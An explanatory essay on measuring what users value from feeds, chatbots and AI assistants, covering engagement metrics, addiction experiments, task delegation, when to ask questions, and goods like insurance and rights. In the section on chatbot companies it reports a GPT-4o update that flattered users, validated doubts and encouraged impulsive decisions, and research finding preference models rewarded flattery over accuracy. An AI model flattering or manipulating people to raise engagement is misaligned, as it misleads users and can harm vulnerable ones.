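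Suppose Ana's streaming service can suggest a 40-minute documentary, worth 30 units of value to her, or two hours of a drama (three episodes), worth 60. On Thursday she could call her sister instead, which would be worth 0.6 units a minute. On Sunday her sister is away, and Ana's best alternative is worth 0.2 units a minute.

| | Minutes | Value | Net benefit on Thursday | Net benefit on Sunday |
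|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 40 | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| Drama | 120 | 60 | −12 | 36 |

A system that maximises minutes suggests the drama on both evenings. One that maximises benefit net of her best alternative suggests the documentary on Thursday and the drama on Sunday. Measuring how much she enjoys what she watches wouldn't fix the first system, because the drama also scores higher on enjoyment, 60 to 30. The system lacks information about the phone call, which isn't in her viewing history.

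If Ana always weighed her alternatives, she would turn down the drama on Thursday herself, and the minutes she did spend would be fairly good evidence of value. But people sometimes watch one more episode than they meant to, which suggests that they don't always weigh their alternatives.

### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turn that doubt into a model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading users' behavior, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

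Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every post, the impulsive self reacts first. With probability $p$ it likes the post, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average of $\bar v$ from each post until it has had enough, and nothing from any post after that. The probability that it still wants more after a given post is $q$. Each post also takes up time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. On average, then,

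$$\text{posts seen} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term comes from the posts she wants and the second from the posts she sees after the point where she would rather have stopped. Kleinberg and his coauthors call $p$ the moreishness of the content, by analogy with potato chips. Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and she stays away if it expects a loss.

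Suppose a post is worth 3 while she still wants it, and the time it takes is worth 1.

| | $q$ | $p$ | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 80% | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Feed that interests her for longer | 90% | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish feed | 80% | 83% | 10 | 5 |
| Even more moreish feed | 80% | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 80% | 92% | 0 | 0 |

Two different changes to the original feed each double her session to ten posts, but one doubles her benefit and the other halves it. A platform that sees only session length can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making the feed more moreish because her sessions keep getting longer, she eventually quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

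Moreish content isn't always bad for her, since posts that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If $\bar v$ is $3 + p$ instead of 3, her benefit peaks at about 11.5, when $p$ is 55% and she sees about six posts. As $p$ rises further, her sessions lengthen but her benefit falls. Her sessions are longest, at around 20 posts, when $p$ is about 94% and her benefit is back to zero. Longer sessions are therefore a sign of greater benefit only up to about six posts.

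Minutes spent can be a misleading measure of value even when people don't act on impulse, because content can hold them for longer by taking longer to give them what they came for. Suppose each tutorial takes up time worth 1 to the viewer. Five good tutorials worth 3 each then give a net benefit of 10, while fifteen padded ones worth 1.5 each take three times as long and give a net benefit of 7.5. Maximising engagement does little harm if no content strongly tempts people to keep watching and every item has roughly equal value, but a large video site is unlikely to meet both conditions.

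These conclusions depend on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real ones, although some people's reflective selves may be too strict about fun. The second is that the user correctly predicts how a visit will go. This implies that anyone who keeps coming back benefits on the whole, which is more reassuring than the evidence from experiments.

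### Paying people to scroll less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured how much social media people use against their own wishes. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and recorded their screen time with a phone app. They counted web browsers as social media, along with Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube, so their totals are larger than the term "social media" suggests.

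In one experiment, researchers offered some participants \$2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. This suggests that part of social media use is habit, because use should have returned to its old level if people had only been responding to the money.

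Other participants got a tool that let them set daily limits on their own apps, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 89% used it, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay \$4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks. Someone whose choices always matched her plans would have no reason to pay for limits on her own phone use.

The researchers combined the two results in a model and estimated that people would use 31% less social media, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no problems with self-control. This excess varied widely, from under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 for 13%. A system that discounted everyone's minutes by a third would therefore be wrong about most people.

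Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in the policy brief *Digital addiction*, value the loss from this excess use at \$4.62 per person over three weeks, under simplifying assumptions. The excess is about 17 hours, so the loss is about 28 cents an hour. At the \$19 that Lyft's customers would pay to avoid an hour's wait, it would be over \$300. The brief's figure is much lower because people still get something out of the extra scrolling, even when it isn't quite worth the time. The brief also cites estimates that single platforms give Americans between \$50 billion and more than \$300 billion a year in consumer surplus, so it would be wrong to count every minute as either a loss or a gain.

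The effects on well-being were small too. The paid group's overall score rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were statistically insignificant. In an experiment that Allcott and other coauthors published in 2025, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks also improved only slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations on a similar index.

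The 48-minute estimate comes from volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos spread to every platform. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the tool work better than it would on an ordinary phone. But reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated excess. Participants underestimated how much they would use the apps, which is a problem for the two-selves model because people who misjudge their future use may keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off.

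Research by Bursztyn and coauthors, also published in 2025, points to a different problem. Users report a positive benefit from social media when they consider only their own use, but the benefit turns negative once the researchers count the effects on people who don't use it. If all of Ana's friends spend their evenings on an app, joining them may be her best option, because nobody is free to come over. Her net benefit looks large partly because the app has made her alternatives worse. Subtracting the value of her best alternative, as in the example of the drama and the documentary, doesn't correct for this.

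These questions now matter in court. In March 2026, in the first lawsuit over social media addiction to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded \$6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to separate addictive features from ones that are simply engaging. Both increase the time people spend, but people choosing in advance would want to allow themselves more time with an engaging feature and would rather not have an addictive one at all.

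### From watch time to unregretted minutes

Platforms adopted time as a measure because the earlier one, views, was worse. YouTube's recommendations had rewarded views, which favoured videos with misleading or suggestive thumbnails that people opened and then abandoned. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube (2012) announced a new system that favoured videos that increased total viewing, including whatever people watched afterwards. If viewers watch more, YouTube wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier".

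Watch time can identify videos that nobody finishes, but not videos that people finish and wish they hadn't started. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but hadn't decided how it would work.

In 2019, Facebook began asking people in surveys, "Is this post worth your time?" Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) announced that the answers would affect which links people saw. Facebook can't ask everyone about every post, so it uses the answers to predict which other posts people would find worthwhile. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) points out that, unlike likes and comments, the answers mostly come some time after people's immediate reaction to a post. That makes them better evidence of what people think on reflection. But Meta, Facebook's parent company, explains that its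 system combines these predictions with many others into a single relevance score, so a post that people don't find worthwhile can still rank highly.

Gizmodo reported that after buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk said it should optimise for "unregretted true human user minutes", having heard people complain that they spent two hours on TikTok and regretted it. This goal is close to the one the two-selves model supports, because it leaves out the minutes that the reflective self didn't want.

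The company's published figures and code don't exclude time that users regret. In January 2024, Musk celebrated a daily average of 360.7 billion "user seconds" on X, or about 100 million hours. This total included time that users regretted. According to *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024), he chose this measure because he thought it was the hardest to game.

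Twitter's 2023 code already ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted engagement, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explained at the time. The code that X released in January 2026 does the same with fifteen predicted responses, and the update that X (2026) published in May lists the same fifteen. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking a post, opening a photo or lingering. The other four are marking a post "not interested", and muting, blocking or reporting somebody. None of the fifteen is regret or satisfaction. The four negative responses come closest, but they concern single posts and authors, so they can't show that somebody enjoyed every post but regretted the whole evening.

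X could still choose weights that give high scores to sessions people are later glad of, but it doesn't mention doing this in its description of the system.

### What chatbot companies count

A long conversation with a chatbot is even harder to interpret than a long session on a feed. Someone who spends forty minutes on a tax question may be learning a lot or repeatedly correcting the same mistake.

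In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI writes that instead of judging success by time or clicks, it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also says it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a better measure than minutes if the two-selves model is right, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A feed that people can't put down but would rather avoid will have long sessions and few returns. The experiment on social media suggests caution, because people form habits and misjudge their future use. Counting returns also penalises some kinds of success. If a chatbot explains a tax form so well that the user never needs help with it again, she will return less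 often than if it left her slightly confused every year.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a later New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to increase engagement. The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that wouldn't have happened anyway. According to The Decoder, returning users remained one of OpenAI's main measures of success.

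OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that the company would test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, and promised "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, wrote that a cynic would expect OpenAI to optimise for retention and then for revenue per user. OpenAI could do both without breaking its promise. By the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that the advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of \$1 billion a year. Each extra answer is another place to put an advertisement, so OpenAI now has a reason to want longer conversations that it didn't have when it published its 2025 statement.

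Anthropic decided against advertisements in its chatbot, Claude. The company's *Claude is a space to think* argues that they would create an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Avoiding advertisements removes that incentive, but subscriptions also reward a company for customers who keep coming back. The platform in the two-selves model sells no advertisements and still harms its users, because it takes what they do as proof of what they want.

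Both companies have also given users ways to limit their use. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (July 2026) announced a page that summarises when and for what users turn to Claude, so that they can decide whether this fits their goals. They can also set quiet hours or schedule reminders to stop, and can dismiss either.

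In the two-selves model, a break reminder works like a dull post that gives the reflective self a chance to take over. It should shorten sessions a lot when the content is moreish and make little difference otherwise. Neither announcement includes results, so it isn't clear how often people take the breaks. The bedtime campaign shows that a reminder can fail badly if it is fun to watch.

### Can people report their own regret?

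If minutes spent are a misleading measure and people judge best on reflection, a platform could ask them afterwards whether they regret the time. Their answers are useful, but they are a poor target to optimize for.

Regret depends on how people remember an experience, and they remember mostly its most intense moment and its end. A recommender trained to minimise regret could therefore learn to show the best clip last, which would raise people's rating of a dull two hours without improving most of it. People can also have no regrets about an evening because they never thought of what else they could have done with it.

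Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks and viewing times, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, so a platform has to predict most answers from behaviour. Those predictions can bring back the errors the survey was meant to correct. For example, if only people who enjoyed their evening answer, the system will learn that long evenings are good.

Kleinberg and his coauthors suggest using the surveys to find out what kind of content a platform has. If people report more benefit after longer sessions, engagement is probably a reasonable guide. If reported benefit rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too easy to keep consuming, and the platform should help people stop. This requires far fewer survey answers than asking people to rate every post.

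Minimising regret would be the wrong goal even if users' answers about it were perfectly accurate, because people who never open the app have no regret. In the example where moreish posts are also more enjoyable, the user benefits most when she sees about six posts and wishes she had skipped one. Removing the moreishness entirely would eliminate her regret but also lower her benefit from 11.5 to 10.

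Influence is a more serious problem for chatbots than for feeds, because a chatbot talks to the person who will rate it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites 2023 Anthropic research which found that preference models trained on human judgements often favoured well-written flattery over accurate answers that contradicted the user. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer before asking users for ratings should help when the effect of flattery wears off, but it won't help if months of conversation have persuaded someone that her evenings with the chatbot were well spent.

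A platform can also ask people before a session instead of after it. People in the 2020 experiment set limits for the following day, when they weren't being tempted by the next video and didn't have to rely on their memory of the last one. But a limit set yesterday may be too low today, for example if a friend has just posted photographs of her new baby. The researchers therefore let some people extend a limit at once, made others wait two, five or twenty minutes, and didn't let the rest extend it at all. The idea behind the delay is that temptation may fade within minutes, while a good reason to continue doesn't. If Ana still wants the next episode after a two-minute wait, that is better evidence that she values it than if it had started playing by itself.

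## Which activities an assistant should take over

A recommender can suggest a recipe, but somebody still has to cook it. An AI assistant that orders meals, books flights or writes letters can spare a person the activity. If people care only about results, every hour it saves them is a gain, as long as the result is as good and the service costs less than the hour is worth. If they also care about what they do, they lose something when an assistant takes over an activity they value, which is why Ana wouldn't want an assistant to watch a film for her and send a summary.

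### Could somebody else do it?

The third-party criterion, which goes back to Margaret Reid's 1934 textbook, classifies an activity as household production rather than leisure if someone else could do it. Cooking Ana's dinner counts as production because she could hire a cook, but no one else could eat the dinner for her. Coyle and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could now be the third party, in which case Reid's test would identify possible jobs for an assistant.

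Gronau (1976), in *Leisure, Home Production and Work*, draws the distinction slightly differently. Housework is what a person would rather have somebody else do if the cost were low enough, while leisure is almost impossible to enjoy through a surrogate. The two tests give different results for someone who loves cooking. She could hire a cook, so Reid's test counts her cooking as production, but she wouldn't want one at any price, so Gronau's counts it as leisure.

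Gronau's formal model leaves this person out, because it assumes that people don't care whether they make something at home or buy it. It then gives a simple rule for how much housework to do. If $f(H)$ is the value of what $H$ hours of housework produce and $W$ is the hourly wage, a person should stop where

$$f'(H) = W$$

At that point, one more hour of housework would produce exactly what she could earn in an hour.

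People seem to treat housework and leisure differently. Gronau found that, among Israeli wives with similar education, those with jobs did 4.3 hours of paid work a day. Compared with wives without jobs, they spent 2.8 fewer hours on housework and 1.5 fewer hours on leisure, sleep and other physical needs.

Playing with a child is one of Gronau's borderline cases. A babysitter could do it, and the child might have just as much fun, but the parent would miss out. Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects that Reid's test makes the market the implicit standard for unpaid activity. This is a serious problem for a designer who uses the test to choose tasks for an assistant, because the test identifies only what an assistant could take over. A market for babysitters doesn't show that parents want to give up playing with their children.

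### What the hour of cooking is worth

In *A Theoretical Framework For The Measurement Of Well-Being*, Juster, Courant and Dow (1981) named the satisfactions that come directly from activities "process benefits". Juster also helped pioneer the measurement of these benefits. In a 1975 University of Michigan survey, about 2,000 people rated from 0 to 10 how much they generally enjoyed each of 22 activities.

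Such ratings can rank activities, but an assistant also has to compare enjoyment with money. A score of 8 shows that Ana likes cooking, but not whether she values the enjoyment of an hour of it at \$1 or \$10, and that difference can decide whether she should cook. In the earlier example, delivery costs \$23 more than cooking and saves an hour worth \$30. Delivery therefore leaves her \$7 better off if she gets no enjoyment from cooking, but \$3 worse off if she values that enjoyment at \$10 an hour. The two options are equally good if she values it at \$7.

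Spending records don't contain this number. Suppose two neighbours have always cooked because no restaurant delivered to their street. One values the enjoyment of cooking at \$10 an hour and the other doesn't enjoy it at all, but their grocery receipts are identical. When a delivery service opens, an assistant that has only the receipts will treat them the same and be wrong about one of them.

A person may turn down delivery because she likes cooking or because an hour is worth only \$20 to her. If she gets no pleasure from cleaning, offering to take over an hour of it for \$23 would help to tell which. She would accept if she likes cooking and her hour is worth \$30, but refuse if her hour is worth only \$20.

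### Does buying time make people happier?

People bought time long before AI assistants existed, by paying cleaners or taking taxis. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022) summarises a 2017 experiment on this by the psychologists Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues. Sixty working adults in Vancouver received 40 Canadian dollars on each of two weekends. They spent one payment on something that saved time and the other on a material purchase for themselves. They reported better moods and less stress after the time-saving purchase than after the material one.

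The researchers also surveyed about 6,000 people in North America and Europe. According to MPR News' *Need a happiness boost?* (2017), those who spent money to buy time rated their life satisfaction almost a point higher on a ten-point scale. But Medical Xpress' *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* (2017) reports that when the researchers asked 98 working adults how they would spend an unexpected \$40, only 2% chose something that would save time.

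Later evidence casts doubt on the claim that people buy too little time, and so on whether an assistant should encourage them to buy more. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analysed a survey of 15,545 Americans who had applied for loans from one company. Those who bought time were 0.10 standard deviations happier than those who didn't, about half the difference between people who had recently given to charity and those who hadn't. Within individual income brackets, the link between buying time and happiness was statistically insignificant. It was also absent among people who said they valued time over money, whom a designer might expect to gain most.

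Whillans and West ran a much larger experiment in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi, with 1,070 working mothers. For three weeks, some received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, some received the same value in cash and others received nothing. The vouchers reduced the women's unpaid work. On a scale from −3 (decreased a lot) to 3 (increased a lot), women who got vouchers rated the change at −2.27 on average, compared with −0.67 for those who got cash.

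But at the end of the study, the three groups did not differ in well-being, stress or conflict at home. All of them had improved, including the women who got nothing. The well-being results were 41 times more likely if the groups were the same than if they differed. This is strong evidence of no difference in well-being among these women, but three weeks of help may be too short to change much else in a person's life. The study also doesn't show what would happen to richer people who have an assistant for years.

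Part of the problem may lie in how researchers measure happiness. Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues found in *The duration of daily activities has no impact on measures of overall wellbeing* (2022) that people who spent longer on happier activities did not report being happier overall. Either the extra time made little difference, or the measures failed to detect the difference it made. How people use freed time matters too. When American women shifted time from housework to television, the share of their time that was unpleasant hardly fell.

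Whillans's thesis, *Exchanging cents for seconds* (2017), reports that guilt can also undermine the benefit of buying time. Someone who feels guilty about paying another person to scrub her floor might not mind a machine doing it.

### What people want machines to do

For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and how-to articles, and asked 1,461 Americans to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each activity received 50 ratings. Respondents most wanted robots to do tedious jobs, such as scrubbing the bathroom floor, and least wanted them to take over recreation, such as playing games. Li and colleagues then used the ratings to choose tasks for testing robots in simulation.

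*Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched these ratings with American time diaries and with reports of how people felt during each activity. The desire for a robot was almost uncorrelated with the time people spent on an activity (0.03). It was stronger for activities during which people reported less happiness (a correlation of −0.36 with happiness) and more pain (0.30).

Preparing food and drink took more time than any other household activity, but it was the one people least wanted to automate. They were much keener to hand over the cleaning up afterwards, which they enjoyed less. We would expect this if cooking has process benefits and cleaning up doesn't. An assistant should therefore consider the parts of an activity separately, because someone who wants help with dinner may still want to do the cooking.

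The lack of correlation between the time people spend on an activity and their wish to automate it is weaker evidence than it looks. If only results mattered, people should gain most from automating whatever takes up most of their time. But Li and colleagues' respondents rated single tasks, such as changing the sheets, and Ray and colleagues averaged these ratings into broad categories. Someone who rated one cooking task wasn't thinking about all the hours she spends on food in a year. The data on wishes, hours and feelings also came from different people, so the correlations can't show that individuals want to automate what they themselves dislike.

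In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The workers first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. When workers rated a task at least 3, their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work, which they chose in 69% of cases.

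Workers were less likely to want a task automated if they enjoyed it (correlation −0.28). Asking about enjoyment first may have strengthened this link, though it also made the answers more considered. In arts, design and media, the average desire for automation was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. One worker wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but to do "no content creation".

Developers may not be automating the tasks people most want to hand over. Shao and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.17) between what workers wanted automated and what experts thought AI could do. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks and estimated each task's exposure to AI from patents. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom. Coyle and colleagues found that people at home use Google's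 Gemini more for education, household management and dealing with services than the time they spend on those activities would suggest. They use it less for housework and preparing food, where a chatbot can help with planning but can't do the physical work.

The most recent of these surveys, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), covers both home and work. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do, from none (0) to all of it (4). The average was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted AI to do slightly less. After accounting for other factors, the researchers found that ratings were about 0.3 points lower among people who were "extremely worried" than among those "not at all worried", and about 1.9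 points higher among people who trusted the AI completely than among those who had no trust in it.

People may refuse an assistant's help because they expect it to do the job badly, so its designers shouldn't assume that they are protecting something they enjoy. People who doubt its ability will probably refuse less often as it improves, whereas a keen cook will probably refuse help with cooking as often as before.

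### Shopping for somebody else

Shopping is one activity that assistants already take over. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) lists Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys products from other brands' sites, and Alexa for Shopping, a personalised shopping assistant. Such agents can save a buyer time searching, but this doesn't mean they account for the time she will spend using the product.

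Suppose an agent is choosing between two shirts. One costs \$25 and needs six minutes of ironing after each of 50 washes, or five hours in total. The other costs \$45 and needs no ironing. The \$45 shirt is the better buy for anyone who would pay more than \$4 to avoid an hour of ironing, but an agent that compares only price and ratings might well choose the cheaper one.

Researchers have mostly tested agents for other kinds of mistake. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduces a framework for evaluating agents and examines how they respond to price, ratings, reviews and product descriptions, and to a platform's choices about position, promotions and sponsorship. It also predicts that agents will reduce the effort of searching, but the attributes it lists don't include the time a product takes to use. An agent that resists every sponsored listing could therefore still buy products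 that take up its owner's time, such as shirts that need ironing.

*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) studies agents that receive a description of the buyer in words, without explicit numerical limits, which is probably closer to how people will use them. "A busy nurse who hates ironing" gives an agent useful information about time, but the agent still has to guess how much an hour is worth to her. GPT-4o's answers about car journeys showed that such a guess can depend heavily on the prices the model happens to see. The buyer may also enjoy browsing for clothes, in which case an agent that does all her shopping saves her time she would rather spend browsing.

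### When a question costs more than a mistake

An assistant can ask what someone prefers instead of guessing, but each question uses some of the time and attention it is meant to save. Let $p$ be the chance of a mistake that an answer would prevent, $L$ the cost of that mistake and $c$ the cost of answering. The question is worth asking only if

$$pL > c$$

Suppose Ana's time is worth \$30 an hour and she needs 30 seconds to read a question and reply. If she is waiting for a bus, answering costs her about 25 cents. If she is in the middle of a difficult chapter and needs another five minutes to get back into it, the cost is \$2.75.

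| Question | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss | Ask at the bus stop? | Interrupt her reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bin bags? | 10% | \$1 | \$0.10 | No | No |
| Which curry? | 10% | \$8 | \$0.80 | Yes | No |
| Which day for the flight? | 2% | \$300 | \$6.00 | Yes | Yes |

The assistant could save the question about curry until she puts the book down, or ask it along with other questions so that she loses her place only once. It should also ask less often when a mistake is easy to undo, since $L$ is then small. All this depends on a good estimate of $p$, because an overconfident assistant will ask too rarely and book some flights for the wrong day.

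A question about a lasting taste can be worth more than its benefit to the first decision, because the answer also applies to later ones. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Ana values the enjoyment she gets from cooking at \$10 an hour or gets none. Ordering delivery is the better guess, but there is a 50% chance that it leaves her \$3 worse off each night, an expected loss of \$1.50. Asking avoids that loss at every dinner, so even if the question interrupts her reading, she is better off by the second one.

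Requests for approval can use up all the time an assistant saves. If an assistant does 20 small jobs a day that would each have taken a user three minutes, it seems to save her an hour. But if she needs a minute to check each job and two more to return to what she was doing, she saves no time. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research on the effort of prompting AI and checking its work.

They conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while they keep the final say. One respondent wanted the AI to work autonomously but let them "approve and review major changes". That fits the rule above, because mistakes in major changes would do the most harm. Yet only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or some other form of control. Other respondents may have taken that control for granted, since they were asked only how they would like the AI to do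 the task.

### Skills and relationships that need practice

A person's skill is part of her household technology, and it usually improves with practice. Suppose a beginner values her enjoyment of cooking at \$10 an hour and her time at \$30 an hour. Once she can make dinner in an hour, each dinner she cooks will leave her \$3 better off than delivery. But her first 30 dinners take half an hour longer on average. Those 15 extra hours cost her \$300, at a net \$20 an hour, so she has to cook 100 dinners in all to break even. An assistant that compared the options one evening at a time would order delivery every night, so she would never learn to cook.

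There is some evidence that people put less effort into work they share with AI and get less satisfaction from it. In the research that Wheeler and colleagues review, workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. People who published text that AI had written for them felt less ownership of it, and some young professionals felt that using ChatGPT made their achievements count for less. These losses may lead to a loss of skill, but testing that would require asking people to do the work again without AI.

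Losing a skill isn't always bad. Coyle and colleagues point out that washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators gave people, mainly women, more leisure and allowed them to take paid jobs. Few of them would have been better off staying skilled at washing sheets by hand. A skill is worth preserving if its owner enjoys using it, may have to manage without the assistant, or needs it to check the assistant's work. For example, someone who can no longer read a contract can't tell whether her assistant has summarised it correctly.

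Handing over an activity can also change relationships. If an assistant writes Ana's birthday message to a friend, the message may be better than the one she would have written, but the friend may have wanted a sign that she had thought of him. Wheeler and colleagues found that people most often wanted AI to do the entire task in communication (25.3% of answers). But communication is a broad category, and people who want to hand over routine messages may not want to hand over a letter to a grieving friend. For mental health and emotional support, people wanted AI to do none of the task in 31.8% of answers.

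The effects on a family can be good, too. Ray and colleagues cite studies in which men and children began to help with cleaning after a robot vacuum arrived. The vacuum saved time and also changed who was willing to clean. A model that recorded only the hours saved would leave out that benefit, as well as the loss if a family stopped cooking together.

People's tastes may adapt to what an assistant does, so it can't easily correct its mistakes by waiting to see whether they are content. Juster and colleagues noted that the satisfaction people get from activities can adjust to their constraints, so changing those constraints can change their preferences. After a year of delivered dinners, Ana may no longer miss cooking, even if she would have gone on enjoying it. If the assistant takes over only the washing-up, she keeps cooking and can still find out whether she likes it.

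## Goods that take none of their owner's time

Ana pays \$400 a year for home insurance. She has never made a claim and thinks about the policy only when the bill arrives. An activity model can record what the policy costs her, but there is hardly any activity it can count as a benefit.

Goods like this test the claim that activities are what people value. In Evans's version of the theory, utility depends only on the hours spent on each activity, so two years with the same timetable are equally good. A broader version also counts how the hours feel. In both versions, something that changes neither how a person spends her hours nor how those hours feel is worth nothing to her. If she would still pay for it, she must value something besides her activities.

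### Insurance, savings and clean air

An assistant that searched Ana's diaries for the benefits of her insurance would find none, and might wrongly advise her to cancel it and eat out more. An activity model can avoid this mistake by valuing the days she might have as well as the days she has had.

Suppose Ana spends \$40,000 a year on everything she does, and the value of her activities rises with the logarithm of that spending. Each year there is a 1% chance of a fire that would cost her \$30,000. Her losses with and without insurance are then

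$$\ln\frac{40{,}000}{39{,}600} \approx 0.0101 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times \ln\frac{40{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0139$$

She should keep the policy. It would be worth buying at any price up to about \$550, even though it changes nothing she does in 99 years out of 100.

Savings work in a similar way. An assistant that planned one week at a time would spend Ana's savings on taxis and takeaways, while one that planned for her whole life would leave enough for her old age. Juster and colleagues allow for this by treating human time and wealth inherited from the past as the two basic limits on a society's resources. They count family networks, air and security as wealth, along with ordinary capital. Changes in this wealth affect future well-being, so a good that takes no time today can still matter through what people do later.

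Clean air is easier to overlook because nobody buys it. Suppose Ana could move to a flat beside a motorway and cut her commute by ten minutes each way. Over 230 working days she would save about 77 hours, worth \$1,530 at \$20 an hour. Her diaries and receipts contain nothing about air, so an activity model would recommend the move. If the fumes eventually make her ill, she may lose far more time than she saved. The model errs because its household technology omits the effect of dirty air on later activities. Its designers could add that effect without changing what counts as valuable in the model.

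Savings that the owner never means to spend can't be treated as one of the owner's activities. A widow with \$200,000 may need only \$120,000 for the rest of her life and be keeping the other \$80,000 for her grandson. A model that considered only her own activities would recommend that she spend the \$80,000 on things like cruises.

### What people can do and be

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, agrees with activity modellers that goods are only means. He compares two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more but is more undernourished, because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. A model that valued quantities of food would wrongly rank that person above the other.

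But Sen replaces goods with "functionings", the living conditions a person achieves, which include states such as being well nourished as well as activities such as entertaining friends. People don't set aside time for being well nourished, and it doesn't compete for time with being safe or respected, since a person can be all three all day. Such states don't fit naturally into a timetable that has to add up to 24 hours.

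Sen also values capabilities, meaning a person's ability to achieve functionings, and these help to explain why people care about legal rights they don't use. In his later paper *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he asks whether human rights can be seen as entitlements to certain basic capabilities. Suppose two women spend every evening at home and like it equally, but one of them lives under a curfew. Their diaries are identical, so an activity model assigns no benefit to lifting the curfew.

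Rights can serve as insurance. Someone who has never needed a lawyer may need one next year, and an activity model can value that possibility. But insurance explains less of a right's value as the chance of using it approaches zero. Many people who are sure they will never want to go out at night would still object to a law against it, because it puts somebody else in charge of their evenings. An assistant that could sell that freedom for \$50 a year would be wrong to do so without asking them.

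### Different lives that fill the same hours

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that can give people any experience they like. Someone floating in a tank would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not merely experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

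The first reason supports the activity model over the view that only how time feels matters, because the woman in the tank isn't writing anything. The other two are reasons not to value activities alone. Nozick asks why we should care only about "how our time is filled" and not about what we are.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these intuitions. A reader may refuse to plug in because she doubts the machine would work, although in the story it does, or because she dislikes drastic change, which has little to do with value. Readers also disagree about what the argument is, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that the passage may be a kind of Rorschach test.

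In 1989 Nozick added a less exotic and more persuasive example. A man is proud of his art, but his friends and the critics only pretend to admire it and laugh behind his back. His wife has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few people would want such a life for their children, however pleasant it felt.

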